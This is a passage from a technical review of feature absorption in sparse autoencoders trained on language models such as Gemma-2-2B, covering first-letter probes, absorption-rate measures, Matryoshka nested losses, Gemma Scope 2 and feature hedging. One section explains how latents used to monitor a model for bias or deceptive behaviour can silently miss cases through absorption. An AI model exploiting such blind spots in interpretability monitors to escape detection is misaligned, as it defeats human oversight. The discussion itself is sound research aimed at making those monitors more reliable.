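Chanin and colleagues gave the model a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unfinished line for a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the new word's token. A linear probe is a classifier that learns from labelled examples one direction in activation space that indicates a concept. They then looked for autoencoder latents whose encoder directions resembled the probe's.

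In the Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the latent's firings that are correct) and recall (the share of the concept's occurrences on which it fires). But latent 6510 does not fire on "short", although a probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on other variants of the word, such as "SHORT".

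Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does, so it adds roughly the normal amount of the "starts with S" direction. This is the same pattern as in the toy models, but it could easily be missed by looking only at the cosine similarity.

The right amount of a direction does not prove that the model uses it. Chanin and colleagues therefore ran an ablation, in which they set one latent's activation to zero and measured the change in the model's answer. They scored the answer by

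$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \ne y} g_l ,$$

where $g_l$ is the model's score (logit) for the letter $l$ as the next token and $y$ is the correct letter. They also added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back to its output, so that inserting the autoencoder did not by itself change the model's behaviour. Turning off latent 1085 on "short" changed $m$ by more than 6. Every other latent had an effect well below 0.5.

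Latent 1085 presumably also carries the meaning of "short", which could have caused the effect. In a second ablation, Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe direction from the latent by replacing its decoder direction $d$ with $d - (d\cdot p)\,p$, where $p$ is the unit-length probe direction. Turning off what remained no longer had a significant effect on the spelling. The model's ability to identify S as the first letter of "short" thus depended on the small component of latent 1085 along the probe direction.

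### Counting absorbed tokens

Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a measure, the absorption rate, which they compute separately for each letter. They first find the latents that together represent the letter. To do this, they use a $k$-sparse probe, a linear probe limited to $k$ latents, and increase $k$ as long as each added latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This keeps harmless splitting, such as separate latents for "l" and "L", from being counted as absorption.

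Next they collect the tokens that the ordinary probe classifies correctly but on which none of the $k$ latents fires. On these tokens they estimate each active latent's ablation effect with integrated gradients, an approximation that avoids a separate run of the model for every latent. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the runner-up by at least 1.0. The rate is

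$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens that the probe classifies correctly}} .$$

For letters with more than 200 missed tokens, they test a random 200 and estimate the total from those.

They set the thresholds by inspecting examples, but the result does not depend much on the exact values. They report that any F1 threshold between 0.01 and 0.05, any cosine threshold up to 0.05, and any lead threshold between 0.5 and 3.0 would work. Most absorbing latents have a cosine between 0.05 and 0.15.

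The measure probably undercounts absorption. If two latents share the parent's direction, it is possible that neither leads by 1.0. If the parent's latent still fires weakly, as in the toy models with partial absorption, the token is not counted. Chanin and colleagues call the measure a conservative baseline.

The ablation test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Around layer 18, the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, copy the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. From then on, an ablation at the word's position changes almost nothing, whether or not a latent has absorbed the letter. Chanin and colleagues expect absorption to continue in the later layers but cannot show this with the test.

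Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight evaluations for sparse autoencoders, adapted the measure to every layer. They also count partial absorption and absorption by several latents at once, because manual inspection had turned up cases that the original missed. Chanin and colleagues had already sketched how to do without the ablation. For each latent, one calculates how much of the activation's component along the probe comes from that latent:

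$$\frac{z_i\,(d_i \cdot p)}{x \cdot p} .$$

A latent counts as absorbing if it supplies a large enough share, which is 40% in the SAEBench settings. This version is faster and more inclusive, but it does not show that the model uses the direction. Rates from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

### Rates by width and sparsity

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including the Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The rate was higher in wider autoencoders and in those with a lower L0. It varied considerably between letters and showed no clear pattern across layers. To check whether absorption was specific to Gemma or JumpReLU, they trained autoencoders with an l1 penalty on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK autoencoders on the Llama model. These all showed absorption too. The l1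 autoencoders had an L0 between 25 and 110, so the check does not cover much denser ones.

Chanin and colleagues plot the Gemma Scope rates without tabulating them, but later work gives figures for the same model. Bussmann and colleagues report a rate of 0.49 for BatchTopK autoencoders at an L0 of 40, against 0.05 for their proposed nested design. The most detailed figures come from *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, which tests 36 of the SAEBench autoencoders at layer 12. Its inputs are the 168,964 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space. The table gives results for five of the autoencoders. In it, a child's latent is any latent with at least half of its firings on tokens that begin with a given letter, excluding the latents that stand for the letter itself.

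| Autoencoder | L0 | Absorption rate, all tokens pooled | How often the parent's latent fires when a child's does | Precision of the parent's latent | F1 of the parent's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4k latents | 40 | 4% | 65% | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| TopK, 65k latents | 40 | 41% | 41% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| TopK, 65k latents | 160 | 3% | 91% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| TopK, 65k latents | 640 | 0% | 99% | 0.16 | 0.19 |
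| ReLU, 65k latents | 187 | 12% | 65% | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Both trends fit the sparsity penalty argument, under which absorption should increase when more children have latents of their own and decrease when $K$ is higher. With 65,000 latents, the rate fell from 41% to 3% as $K$ rose from 40 to 160.

As absorption fell, the precision of the parent's latent also fell, from 0.80 to 0.42, and at $K = 640$ the latent fired on at least half the tokens of about nine different letters, so it did not become a good detector. This supports Chanin and colleagues' view that changing the width or the sparsity does not solve the problem. But their statement that every autoencoder shows absorption needs a qualification, because in some the rate is close to zero.

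The average rate also depends on how letters are weighted. When each letter counts equally, TopK autoencoders with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 40 have rates of 22–32%, well below the pooled 41%. Letters that begin many tokens must therefore have higher rates than those that begin few, as one would expect if more children mean more absorption. With letters still weighted equally, no TopK autoencoder with an L0 of 160 or more exceeded 2.4%, and no ReLU autoencoder exceeded 7.8%.

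The low absorption rates for ReLU autoencoders are partly misleading, because the rate can also be low when the parent latent is missing altogether. In ReLU autoencoders with an L0 below about 50, the latents closest to a letter's probe fired on only 9–70% of that letter's tokens, and no other latent supplied the letter's direction on the tokens they missed. These autoencoders had no proper latent for the letter, so there was little to absorb.

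*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* also examines why the parent's latent fails to fire when a child's latent does. In a TopK autoencoder, the parent's value before the selection step can be zero or less, or it can be positive but too small to rank among the top $K$. At $K = 20$, the parent's value was positive on 85–96% of these tokens, compared with 2–12% for a random latent, so the encoder usually still detected the letter to some degree. However, the parent was seldom close to being selected. At $K = 80$ and above, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900. A TopK encoder only needs to weaken the parent's response enough for other latents to outrank it, whereas the encoder in the toy model of full absorption cancels the response completely.

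### Whether the absorbing latents are children

In the toy model, the parent feature is present whenever the child is. This often fails for the latents that absorb first letters in Gemma-2-2B. In the TopK autoencoder with 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, latent 3477 is the main one for S, with a recall of 0.77. It misses 682 of the held-out S tokens. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* counts 486 of these as absorbed, 306 of them by latent 2108. That latent fires on "stasis" and "STOR", but also on "isStatic" and "RestController". Only 56% of the tokens it fires on begin with S, so it seems to represent the letters "st" anywhere in a token.

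(From the recall, the test set must contain roughly 3,000 S tokens, so absorption affects about 16% of them. For all letters together the figure is 4%, and a low average can therefore conceal a large gap for one concept.)

Across 31 autoencoders with absorption, the paper identifies 7,067 absorbing latents. It counts a latent as lying inside its parent's latent if at least 70% of its firings are on tokens where the parent's latent also fires, and none of the 7,067 meets this threshold. The paper concludes that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. This test is weak evidence for that conclusion, because absorption itself produces the same result. If a latent for "short" has fully absorbed "starts with S", the two latents never fire together, even though the concept "short" lies entirely within "starts with S".

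A better reason for the conclusion is that about half of the absorbing latents' firings are on tokens that begin with another letter, which strict nesting would rule out. Absorption still occurred in the toy model with imperfect nesting, but there the child appeared without the parent only 5% of the time. The letter latents also tend to fire on tokens with the letter anywhere near the start, so the parent concept that the autoencoder learned may not be quite "starts with S".

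The paper also separates absorption from other causes of misses. In the wider TopK autoencoders with an L0 of 80 or less, absorbing latents accounted for 50–71% of the tokens that the parent's latents missed. Many of the remaining misses seem to come from the language model. For example, the latent for B misses Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-". Of 84 such tokens that the probe classified correctly, only one was absorbed, because the model represents their first letter weakly. Counting every miss as absorption would therefore overstate the effect of the sparsity penalty.

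### Beyond first letters

Spelling is a convenient way to show that absorption exists, but it is an unusual hierarchy. Children such as "short" and "snake" never occur together, which favours absorption. Each letter also has thousands of possible children, because many latents each respond to a single word. In the TopK autoencoder with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, a letter has about 79 absorbing latents. The first letter depends only on the token, while a concept such as "legal text" depends on the context. The 41% rate for first letters therefore can't be used to estimate the rate for legal text, which could be higher or lower.

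The evidence on semantic hierarchies is less direct. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* uses 16 word lists, such as weekdays and months, several of which belong to a broader group, such as "time". For each list and each group, it selects the most specific latent that fires on at least 70% of the words. In 60% of the pairs, the list's latent did not lie inside the group's latent, compared with 13% when a random selection of words from the group replaced the list. The lists therefore have latents of their own that fire largely outside the group's latent. The 60% figure is not an absorption rate, however, because the selection rule excludes any group latent that misses more than 30% of its words, and nobody checked whether the weekday latent supplies the direction for "time". Zhang and colleagues' work on WordNet families does not provide an absorption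 rate either, since it compares decoder directions and does not count missed firings.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* looks for a milder effect, which it calls soft absorption, in autoencoders trained on images. The parent and child are both active, but the parent's activation is weaker when the child's is stronger. The paper builds its hierarchies from latents that tend to fire together, which largely excludes pairs whose parent no longer fires with the child. Even among the remaining pairs, the activations of parents and children in a standard TopK autoencoder were poorly matched in strength. The pattern was similar for two image encoders and for the image activations of Gemma-4 E2B, a small multimodal model. This mismatch resembles the partial absorption in the toy models, and a count of missed firings would overlook it. A weaker parent is not always a fault,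 however, because, as the paper notes, a picture of an egg can be clearer evidence of an egg than of a chicken.

Researchers have also measured absorption in transcoders, which use sparse latents to predict a layer's output from its input. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) applies the SAEBench measure to Gemma-2-2B, using transcoders with an additional linear path from input to output. The absorption score was lower for the transcoder than for the autoencoder at layer 10 (28.6 versus 36.3) and layer 14 (25.0 versus 33.1), but higher at layer 18 (53.3 versus 26.3). The reported spreads, between 13 and 24 points either way, are larger than the differences at layers 10 and 14. The paper does not predict that transcoders will do better on this measure, and its results give no reason to think they avoid absorption.

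The same incentive should exist in crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers or models at once, if their sparsity penalty also applies to each active latent separately. This is a prediction from the objective, and the size of the effect would have to be measured. The evidence is also limited by model size, since the rates above all come from models with fewer than three billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues extend their benchmark to dictionaries of a million latents and to Gemma-2-9B, which is still small by current standards.

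### Using a parent latent as a detector

Suppose someone monitors a model with a latent that appears to detect a general concept. If narrower latents have absorbed part of the concept, the parent's latent can fail to fire while the concept is present and affecting the model's output. Chanin and colleagues raise this concern for latents meant to track bias or deceptive behaviour. The results on first letters do not establish how often this would happen with such concepts, but they do show how hard the gap is to notice. Researchers commonly interpret a latent by reading the inputs on which it fires most strongly. Those inputs can show whether its firings are correct, but they do not include the inputs it misses.

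The misses are also systematic. When latent 1085 replaces latent 6510 on "short", it probably does so on many other occurrences of that word, so collecting more text would not average out the error. Finding these gaps requires examples labelled independently of the latent.

With enough labels, one could train a linear probe instead of using an autoencoder. No Gemma Scope latent matched the probe's F1 score at identifying first letters. Latents from very sparse autoencoders tended to have high precision and low recall, while those from dense autoencoders tended to have low precision and high recall. The best scores came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder can suggest concepts nobody has labeled, but without labels its user cannot measure how often a latent misses its concept.

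Adding the absorbing latents to the detector would recover some of the missed cases, but it would also cause false alarms, because about half of those latents' firings are on tokens that don't start with the letter. For the letter S in the small TopK autoencoder, adding latent 2108 recovers 306 tokens but also makes the detector fire on "isStatic".

Absorption also complicates interventions. Chanin and colleagues tried to change which first letter Gemma-2-2B would name by turning off the latent for the true letter and turning on the latent for another. With the best autoencoders, at layers 7 to 9, the edit often succeeded, but it worked completely on some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption is one possible reason. On a token like "short", the latent for S is already off, so turning it off removes nothing, and another latent keeps the direction for S in the activation.

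## The case for nested reconstruction

Bussmann and colleagues argue that sparsity need not lead to absorption. They call distortions of this kind "artifacts of myopic training objectives", meaning objectives that score the dictionary only as a whole. Under such an objective, a latent for "starts with S" can fail to activate on "short" without worsening the reconstruction, because the latent for "short" makes up the difference. Bussmann and colleagues keep the limit on active latents but also require the more general latents to reconstruct the input on their own.

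The remedy adapts Matryoshka representation learning, a method by Kusupati and colleagues for training vectors whose first few entries also work as a shorter vector. The method is named after Russian nesting dolls. Nabeshima (2024) applied the idea to sparse autoencoders in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. About a week later, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) presented an independently developed version. The paper by Bussmann and colleagues combines the two lines of work.

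### The Matryoshka loss

A Matryoshka autoencoder has the same encoder and decoder as a standard one, but the order of its latents matters. Training uses a set $\mathcal{M}$ of prefix lengths $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n = M$. For each length $m$, the first $m$ latents have to reconstruct the input alone:

$$\hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \le m} z_i\, d_i, \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

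The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the usual auxiliary loss for reviving dead latents. As before, BatchTopK or a penalty on the activations enforces sparsity. The earliest latents contribute to all $n$ reconstructions, while the last ones contribute only to the full reconstruction. The early latents therefore have to be useful without the later ones, which favours general concepts, and the later ones can add detail.

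The extra computation is moderate because all levels share one set of activations. In the BatchTopK version, the encoder runs once and the selection covers the whole dictionary. The decoder then starts from its bias and adds the latents group by group. The loss is the sum of the running total's errors after each group. Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer than training a standard autoencoder.

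The prefix lengths $\mathcal{M}$ can be fixed before training or drawn at random for each batch from a truncated Pareto distribution, which favours short prefixes. Nabeshima used ten random prefixes per batch, always including the full dictionary because the last latents would otherwise get little training. Nabeshima's version also reordered the latents at every batch, putting those that contributed most to the reconstruction first, but Nabeshima later lost confidence that this helped. Bussmann and colleagues compared fixed and random prefixes on Gemma-2-2B and found similar results, though random prefixes did slightly worse on some evaluations. They used fixed prefixes for their main experiment.

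### Why nesting protects the parent's latent

The loss changes the incentive in the earlier example of "starts with S" and "short". On a joint input $w_1 + w_2$, the parent's latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the child's at 1, and the full reconstruction is perfect at every level of absorption $\delta$.

Now add a prefix that contains only the parent's latent. On a joint input, it produces $(1-\delta)\,w_1$, and its squared error is

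$$\lVert w_1 + w_2 - (1-\delta)\,w_1 \rVert^2 = 1 + \delta^2 .$$

An error of 1 is unavoidable because this prefix has no latent for the child. But turning off the parent's latent raises the error to 2, since the parent's direction is then missing too.

Suppose that both levels also have an l1 penalty with weight $\lambda$, as in the toy experiments below. The total loss on a joint input is

$$\underbrace{1 + \delta^2 + \lambda(1-\delta)}_{\text{parent's latent alone}} + \underbrace{\lambda(2-\delta)}_{\text{both latents}} = 1 + 3\lambda + \delta^2 - 2\lambda\delta ,$$

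which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$ if $\lambda$ is below 1. The standard loss is lowest at $\delta = 1$ for any positive $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the parent's latent fires at 0.9 on a joint input instead of falling silent. The frequency of the child does not affect the result, because both the saving and the additional error arise only on joint inputs.

The optimum depends on where the two latents sit in the order. If $n$ prefixes contain the parent's latent without the child's and $c$ prefixes contain both, the same calculation gives

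$$\delta^* = \lambda\,\frac{n + c}{2n},$$

up to a maximum of 1. With five prefixes, a parent in the first group and a child in the last have $n = 4$ and $c = 1$, so $\delta^* = 0.625\lambda$. If the child is in the second group, $n = 1$ and $c = 4$, and $\delta^*$ rises to $2.5\lambda$. Additional prefixes between the two can bring it down towards $\lambda/2$ but no further, so absorption shrinks without vanishing.

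This remainder is specific to l1, which decreases with even a slight reduction in an activation. Under an L0 penalty with one prefix of each kind, partial absorption does not reduce the penalty, while full absorption reduces it by $2\lambda$ but adds 1 to the error. For $\lambda$ below 1/2, the best of these codes therefore has no absorption.

These results assume that the parent's decoder direction stays at $w_1$. A trained autoencoder can tilt that direction towards the children to reduce the error of the inner levels, a distortion known as feature hedging. The derivation also lets the child's decoder direction grow longer. Holding it to unit length has little effect. For $\lambda = 0.1$, the optimum moves from 0.1 to about 0.095.

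BatchTopK has no $\lambda$, but a small example shows a similar effect when the number of active latents is limited. Suppose an input contains the parent, the child and one unrelated feature, all with strength 1, and only two latents can be active. The child's latent is in the last of five groups, and the other two are in the first. In a standard autoencoder, absorption gives an error of 0 because the child's latent adds both parent and child, while leaving out the child gives an error of 1. With nested losses, absorption leaves both parent and child out of four of the five reconstructions, for a total error of 8. Leaving out the child gives an error of 1 at each of the five levels, for a total of 5. Nesting therefore makes it better to leave out the child than to turn off the parent's latent. With only two levels, the two options have the same total error.

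### When the order gives no protection

If no prefix separates the parent from the child, $n$ is zero and the original incentive remains in full. With fixed prefixes, this is true of every pair within the same group. With random prefixes, a cut can fall between any two latents, but it seldom falls between neighbours. Nabeshima suspects that this allows absorption when the child occurs about as often as the parent does without the child, since the two latents may then end up close together.

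If the child's latent comes before the parent's, nesting makes absorption worse. On a joint input, a prefix that contains only the child's latent produces $w_2 + \delta w_1$. Its error is $(1-\delta)^2$, which falls from 1 to 0 as $\delta$ rises from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (complete absorption).

The order of the latents depends on how much each one reduces the error, and so on how often its feature occurs and how strong it is. The loss has no information about which concept implies which. If all features are equally strong, parents should come first, because a parent is at least as common as any of its children. But a child that is much stronger than its parent can come first. A commenter on Nabeshima's post gives the example of a parent with probability 0.3 and strength 2, and a child with probability 0.15 and strength 10. Their average squared contributions are $0.3 \times 2^2 = 1.2$ and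 $0.15 \times 10^2 = 15$, so the autoencoder would probably learn the child first and merge the parent into it. The commenter adds that this may never happen in a real language model.

### Toy data and children's stories

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial 20-dimensional data with a tree of features, in which a feature can occur only if its parent does. They trained one standard and one Matryoshka autoencoder, each with as many latents as features. The Matryoshka autoencoder used random prefixes and an l1 penalty at every level. The standard autoencoder showed the usual absorption. In the Matryoshka autoencoder, parents' latents kept firing alongside their children's, and the decoder directions matched the true features apart from small overlaps.

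The training set-up may have helped the Matryoshka autoencoder. Training adjusted its sparsity penalty to bring the average number of active latents per input to the true average number of features, about 1.23. The paper's appendix lists this control for no other autoencoder. Absorption reduces the number of active latents, so an autoencoder that absorbs features falls below the target, and the control should then weaken the penalty. Nobody knows the right target for a language model.

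Nabeshima reports similar results on a closely related toy model. The autoencoder found the true features on most runs, but sometimes one or a few latents got stuck in a bad state. Parent features' latents also tended to fire slightly more strongly when a child feature was present. Computing the loss for every possible prefix did not remove this slight mixing, so the random choice of prefixes cannot be its only cause.

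The next experiment used a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Nabeshima trained standard autoencoders of six sizes, from 30 to 10,000 latents, to see how a general latent changes as the dictionary grows. In the dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent often did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue". Another latent fired on "Lily" and similar names such as "Lila" and "Luna", and a third fired on "Sue". The activations therefore no longer showed that the model treats the names as female.

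Nabeshima then trained a standard and a Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents each. The Matryoshka autoencoder had a latent with a correlation of 0.98 with the original latent for female words, and it also had separate latents for Lily and Sue. The closest match in the standard autoencoder fired only on variants of "she".

This is a hand-picked example, so Nabeshima also matched every latent in the small dictionaries to its most correlated counterpart in the large ones. At least for the smaller reference dictionaries, the average correlation was higher for the Matryoshka autoencoders at most places in the model, the exceptions being the activations before the first block and the output of the first attention layer. This comparison assumes that small dictionaries contain the right general concepts, and that assumption favours a method that trains a small dictionary inside a large one.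 Nabeshima still found what looked like absorption in the Matryoshka autoencoders, though it seemed rarer.

### Results on Gemma-2-2B

In their main test, Bussmann and colleagues used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 500 million tokens of text. They trained Matryoshka autoencoders with 65,536 latents and prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, at five values of L0 from 20 to 320. The comparison autoencoders came from SAEBench and were trained on the same data in the same order. The table gives the results at an L0 of 40.

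| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The lower rate also holds at another layer and at other widths. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* tested autoencoders at layer 8 with up to 36,864 latents. Absorption stayed around 0.03 at every width for the Matryoshka autoencoder but rose to about 0.29 for BatchTopK. The wider Matryoshka dictionaries also had room for more child features, but their parent latents mostly kept firing.

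However, first letters are a favourable case for the method. Each common letter begins a large share of all tokens, so its latent should easily be among the first 2,048, ahead of the latents for single words. A rarer parent, such as a particular branch of law, could be in the same group as its children, where the loss does not protect it. The first-letter measure would not detect this.

The loss of two percentage points in variance explained was to be expected because, as Nabeshima points out, absorption reduces the number of active latents needed, so at the same L0 an autoencoder without it has fewer left for everything else. Bussmann and colleagues also fed the reconstructions back into the language model. At larger L0 values, the model predicted the next token about as well with the Matryoshka autoencoders as with the others. They suggest that the Matryoshka latents may capture more of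 what the model uses, although the test doesn't examine individual latents.

A further experiment tested whether narrower latents contain more general directions. If the latents for commas and full stops both contain the direction for punctuation, a second, smaller autoencoder (a meta-autoencoder) trained on the decoder directions can use that direction to reconstruct both. For the largest dictionaries compared, which had 36,864 latents, the meta-autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK decoder directions and 42% in the Matryoshka ones. The Matryoshka latents therefore have less in common with each other than the BatchTopK latents do, though still a good deal.

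The choice of prefixes also affected absorption, as the derivation suggests. Bussmann and colleagues tested a variant that weighted each level's loss by the number of latents it added, which gave the small inner levels less influence. Next-token prediction improved to about the level of BatchTopK, but absorption got worse. Using three groups instead of five also improved prediction and increased absorption. Using ten groups reduced absorption slightly but made prediction considerably worse. Since only the nesting changed within each comparison, these results are good evidence that the nesting itself reduces absorption. They also show that this reduction comes with worse prediction, a trade-off researchers can adjust through the number and weight of the levels.

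Matryoshka autoencoders showed no such benefit on small models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers can check latents against the true state of the board. They scored about the same as other designs at low L0 and somewhat worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues think an L0 above 150 may be too high for the chess model's 512-dimensional activations.

### Nesting the number of active latents

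Two later methods also train one autoencoder at several levels at once, but each level limits how many latents can be active instead of which part of the dictionary they can come from. This reverses the effect on parent and child features.

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) applies another method called a Matryoshka SAE to CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. For each input, the method makes several reconstructions from the $k$ most active latents, with $k$ increasing in powers of two, and the loss is a weighted sum of the errors. HierarchicalTopK, from *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025), averages the error over every $k$ from 1 to a maximum $K$. In both methods, any latent in the dictionary can take part at any level if it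 is active enough. On the word "Lily", the latent for that name can therefore be part of even the smallest reconstruction, so the latent for female words never has to reconstruct the input without it.

The table illustrates this consequence with the parent and child example, giving the squared error on a joint input for different kinds of loss term.

| Latents available to the loss term | Error without absorption | Error with full absorption |
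|---|---|---|
| Both latents | 0 | 0 |
| Only the parent's latent (short prefix) | 1 | 2 |
| The single most active latent ($k = 1$) | 1 | 0 |

When only one latent can be active, the best choice is a child's latent that also contains the parent. Nesting over $k$ should therefore add an incentive for absorption, while nesting over prefixes should counteract it. This prediction comes from the objective, as Balagansky and colleagues did not measure absorption. They do report that latents fire less often under their loss than in standard TopK autoencoders, which they link to the pressure to reconstruct well with a single latent. More specific latents would fire less often, but other changes could also explain the result.

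Neither method was designed to solve absorption. Balagansky and colleagues want to let users choose the number of active latents after training. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, one autoencoder with 65,536 latents and $K = 128$ reconstructed activations at least as well as standard autoencoders trained separately for 32, 64 and 128 active latents. Computing the loss for only every eighth value of $k$ worked equally well.

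Zaigrajew and colleagues want a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and they mention absorption only as one possible reason why decoder directions are not exactly perpendicular. On ImageNet, one of their autoencoders left 0.7% of the variance unexplained with 83% of its latents inactive. But its dictionary had eight latents per input dimension, so the active 17% still amounted to about 1.4 latents per dimension. The language model autoencoders that show strong absorption are far sparser. With an L0 of 40 on Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, they use about one active latent for every 58 dimensions.

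### Distilling the most useful latents

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) keeps the nested prefixes and adds a small core of latents that every prefix includes. Its main aim is consistency, because separately trained autoencoders often learn different latents.

Martin-Linares and Ling find the core by repeated training. After each cycle, they estimate how much each latent in the smallest prefix affects the language model's next-token loss by multiplying its activation by the slope of the loss along its decoder direction. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total estimated effect. The next cycle keeps the encoder directions of this set frozen and randomly reinitializes everything else. After seven cycles at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the last two selections shared 197 latents. They then trained new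 autoencoders around these 197 encoder directions at several levels of sparsity. The distilled core stayed in use during training, while a random core of the same size almost stopped firing.

The new autoencoders had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka autoencoders on SAEBench, but automated explanations of their latents became much less accurate at the lowest L0 values. Absorption may be lower because a frozen encoder direction cannot turn away from a child during training, as the parent's does in the derivation. It may also be lower because the core latents in the main version do not count towards the limit on active latents, so turning one off does not make room for another. This exemption cannot be the full explanation, because a version that did count the core latents showed similar overall trends.

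Of these three schemes, only distillation does anything to protect a parent's latent from losing cases to its children, and much of that protection comes from the prefixes. Distillation selects latents by their effect on next-token prediction. It does not identify parents and children, or repair a parent's latent that had already lost some of its cases when it entered the core. Finding the core also takes several complete training runs, although later autoencoders can reuse it without repeating those runs.

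### Gemma Scope 2

At least one large public release uses nested training. In December 2025, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2, a suite of autoencoders and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models. It covers every layer of models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and some of the dictionaries have about a million latents. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025), the team used "a version of Matryoshka loss" because earlier work had found that it reduced absorption.

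The team has not published its own absorption rate. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025), the technical paper, gives neither the prefix lengths nor a comparison with autoencoders trained without nesting. It shows that early latents in the 1-billion-parameter model's autoencoders fire considerably more often than late ones, though the latents are not strictly ordered by frequency. This would be expected if the nested loss had an effect, but a latent can fire often and still miss many of the inputs it should cover.

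Even a low absorption rate in these autoencoders would be hard to credit to nesting alone, because their sparsity penalty is also unusual. It is quadratic around a target $L^*$ for the number of active latents:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\big(\lVert z \rVert_0 - L^*\big)^2 .$$

If training applies this formula to each input as written, turning off a parent's latent lowers the penalty on inputs with more than $L^*$ active latents and raises it on all others. This removes part of the incentive for absorption, even without nested prefixes.

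On its *Gemma Scope* page, Google DeepMind calls the training method state of the art and says it helps "resolve flaws" in the autoencoders. McDougall and colleagues are more cautious in the technical paper. They list whether Matryoshka autoencoders help with feature splitting as one of the open problems they hope other researchers will use the suite to study.

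## The case that reconstruction error and dictionary size are also to blame

A parent's latent can point in the wrong direction even without a sparsity penalty. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that squared error alone mixes parent and child when the dictionary has too few latents for both. If the dictionary has a latent for "animal" but none for "elephant", tilting the "animal" latent slightly towards "elephant" improves the reconstruction of elephants much more than it worsens that of other animals. They call this feature hedging and expect it to be the norm in autoencoders trained on language models, since even very wide dictionaries seem to miss features and almost every feature correlates with some others.

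### How hedging differs from absorption

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty or limit | Squared reconstruction error |
| Features with their own latent | Both parent and child | Only one of the two |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | More absorption | Less hedging |
| Parent's encoder direction | Subtracts some of the child | Adds some of the child |
| Parent's decoder direction | Stays correct | Adds some of the child |
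| Features affected | Parents and children | Any correlated or anti-correlated features |

A smaller dictionary has fewer child latents and therefore less absorption, but it leaves more features without a latent of their own. The first-letter results for Gemma-2-2B fit this, since the narrow TopK autoencoder had much less absorption than the wide one at the same L0, but its letter latents were less precise.

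Hedging tilts a latent's encoder and decoder directions together, so a high cosine between them does not rule it out. Full absorption of one child, by contrast, would lower the cosine to about 0.71 in the toy model, for both the parent's latent and the child's. Zhang and colleagues describe hedging as a mismatch between the two directions, and they argue that it cannot explain their results on Pythia-160m because the median cosine was 0.94.

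### One latent for a parent and its child

Suppose a parent occurs alone with probability 0.3 and together with its child with probability 0.1. As before, their directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The autoencoder has one latent with a unit direction $d$ for both encoding and decoding, no biases and no sparsity penalty. Its output is $(d \cdot x)\,d$ and its squared error is $\lVert x \rVert^2 - (d \cdot x)^2$. The average error is

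$$0.5 - d^\top C\, d, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where 0.5 is the average squared length of the input. The diagonal of $C$ contains the frequencies of parent and child, and the other entries show how often they occur together. The best $d$ is the eigenvector of $C$ with the largest eigenvalue. Writing $d = \cos\theta\, w_1 + \sin\theta\, w_2$ gives

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 \times 0.1}{0.4 - 0.1} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \theta \approx 17^\circ .$$

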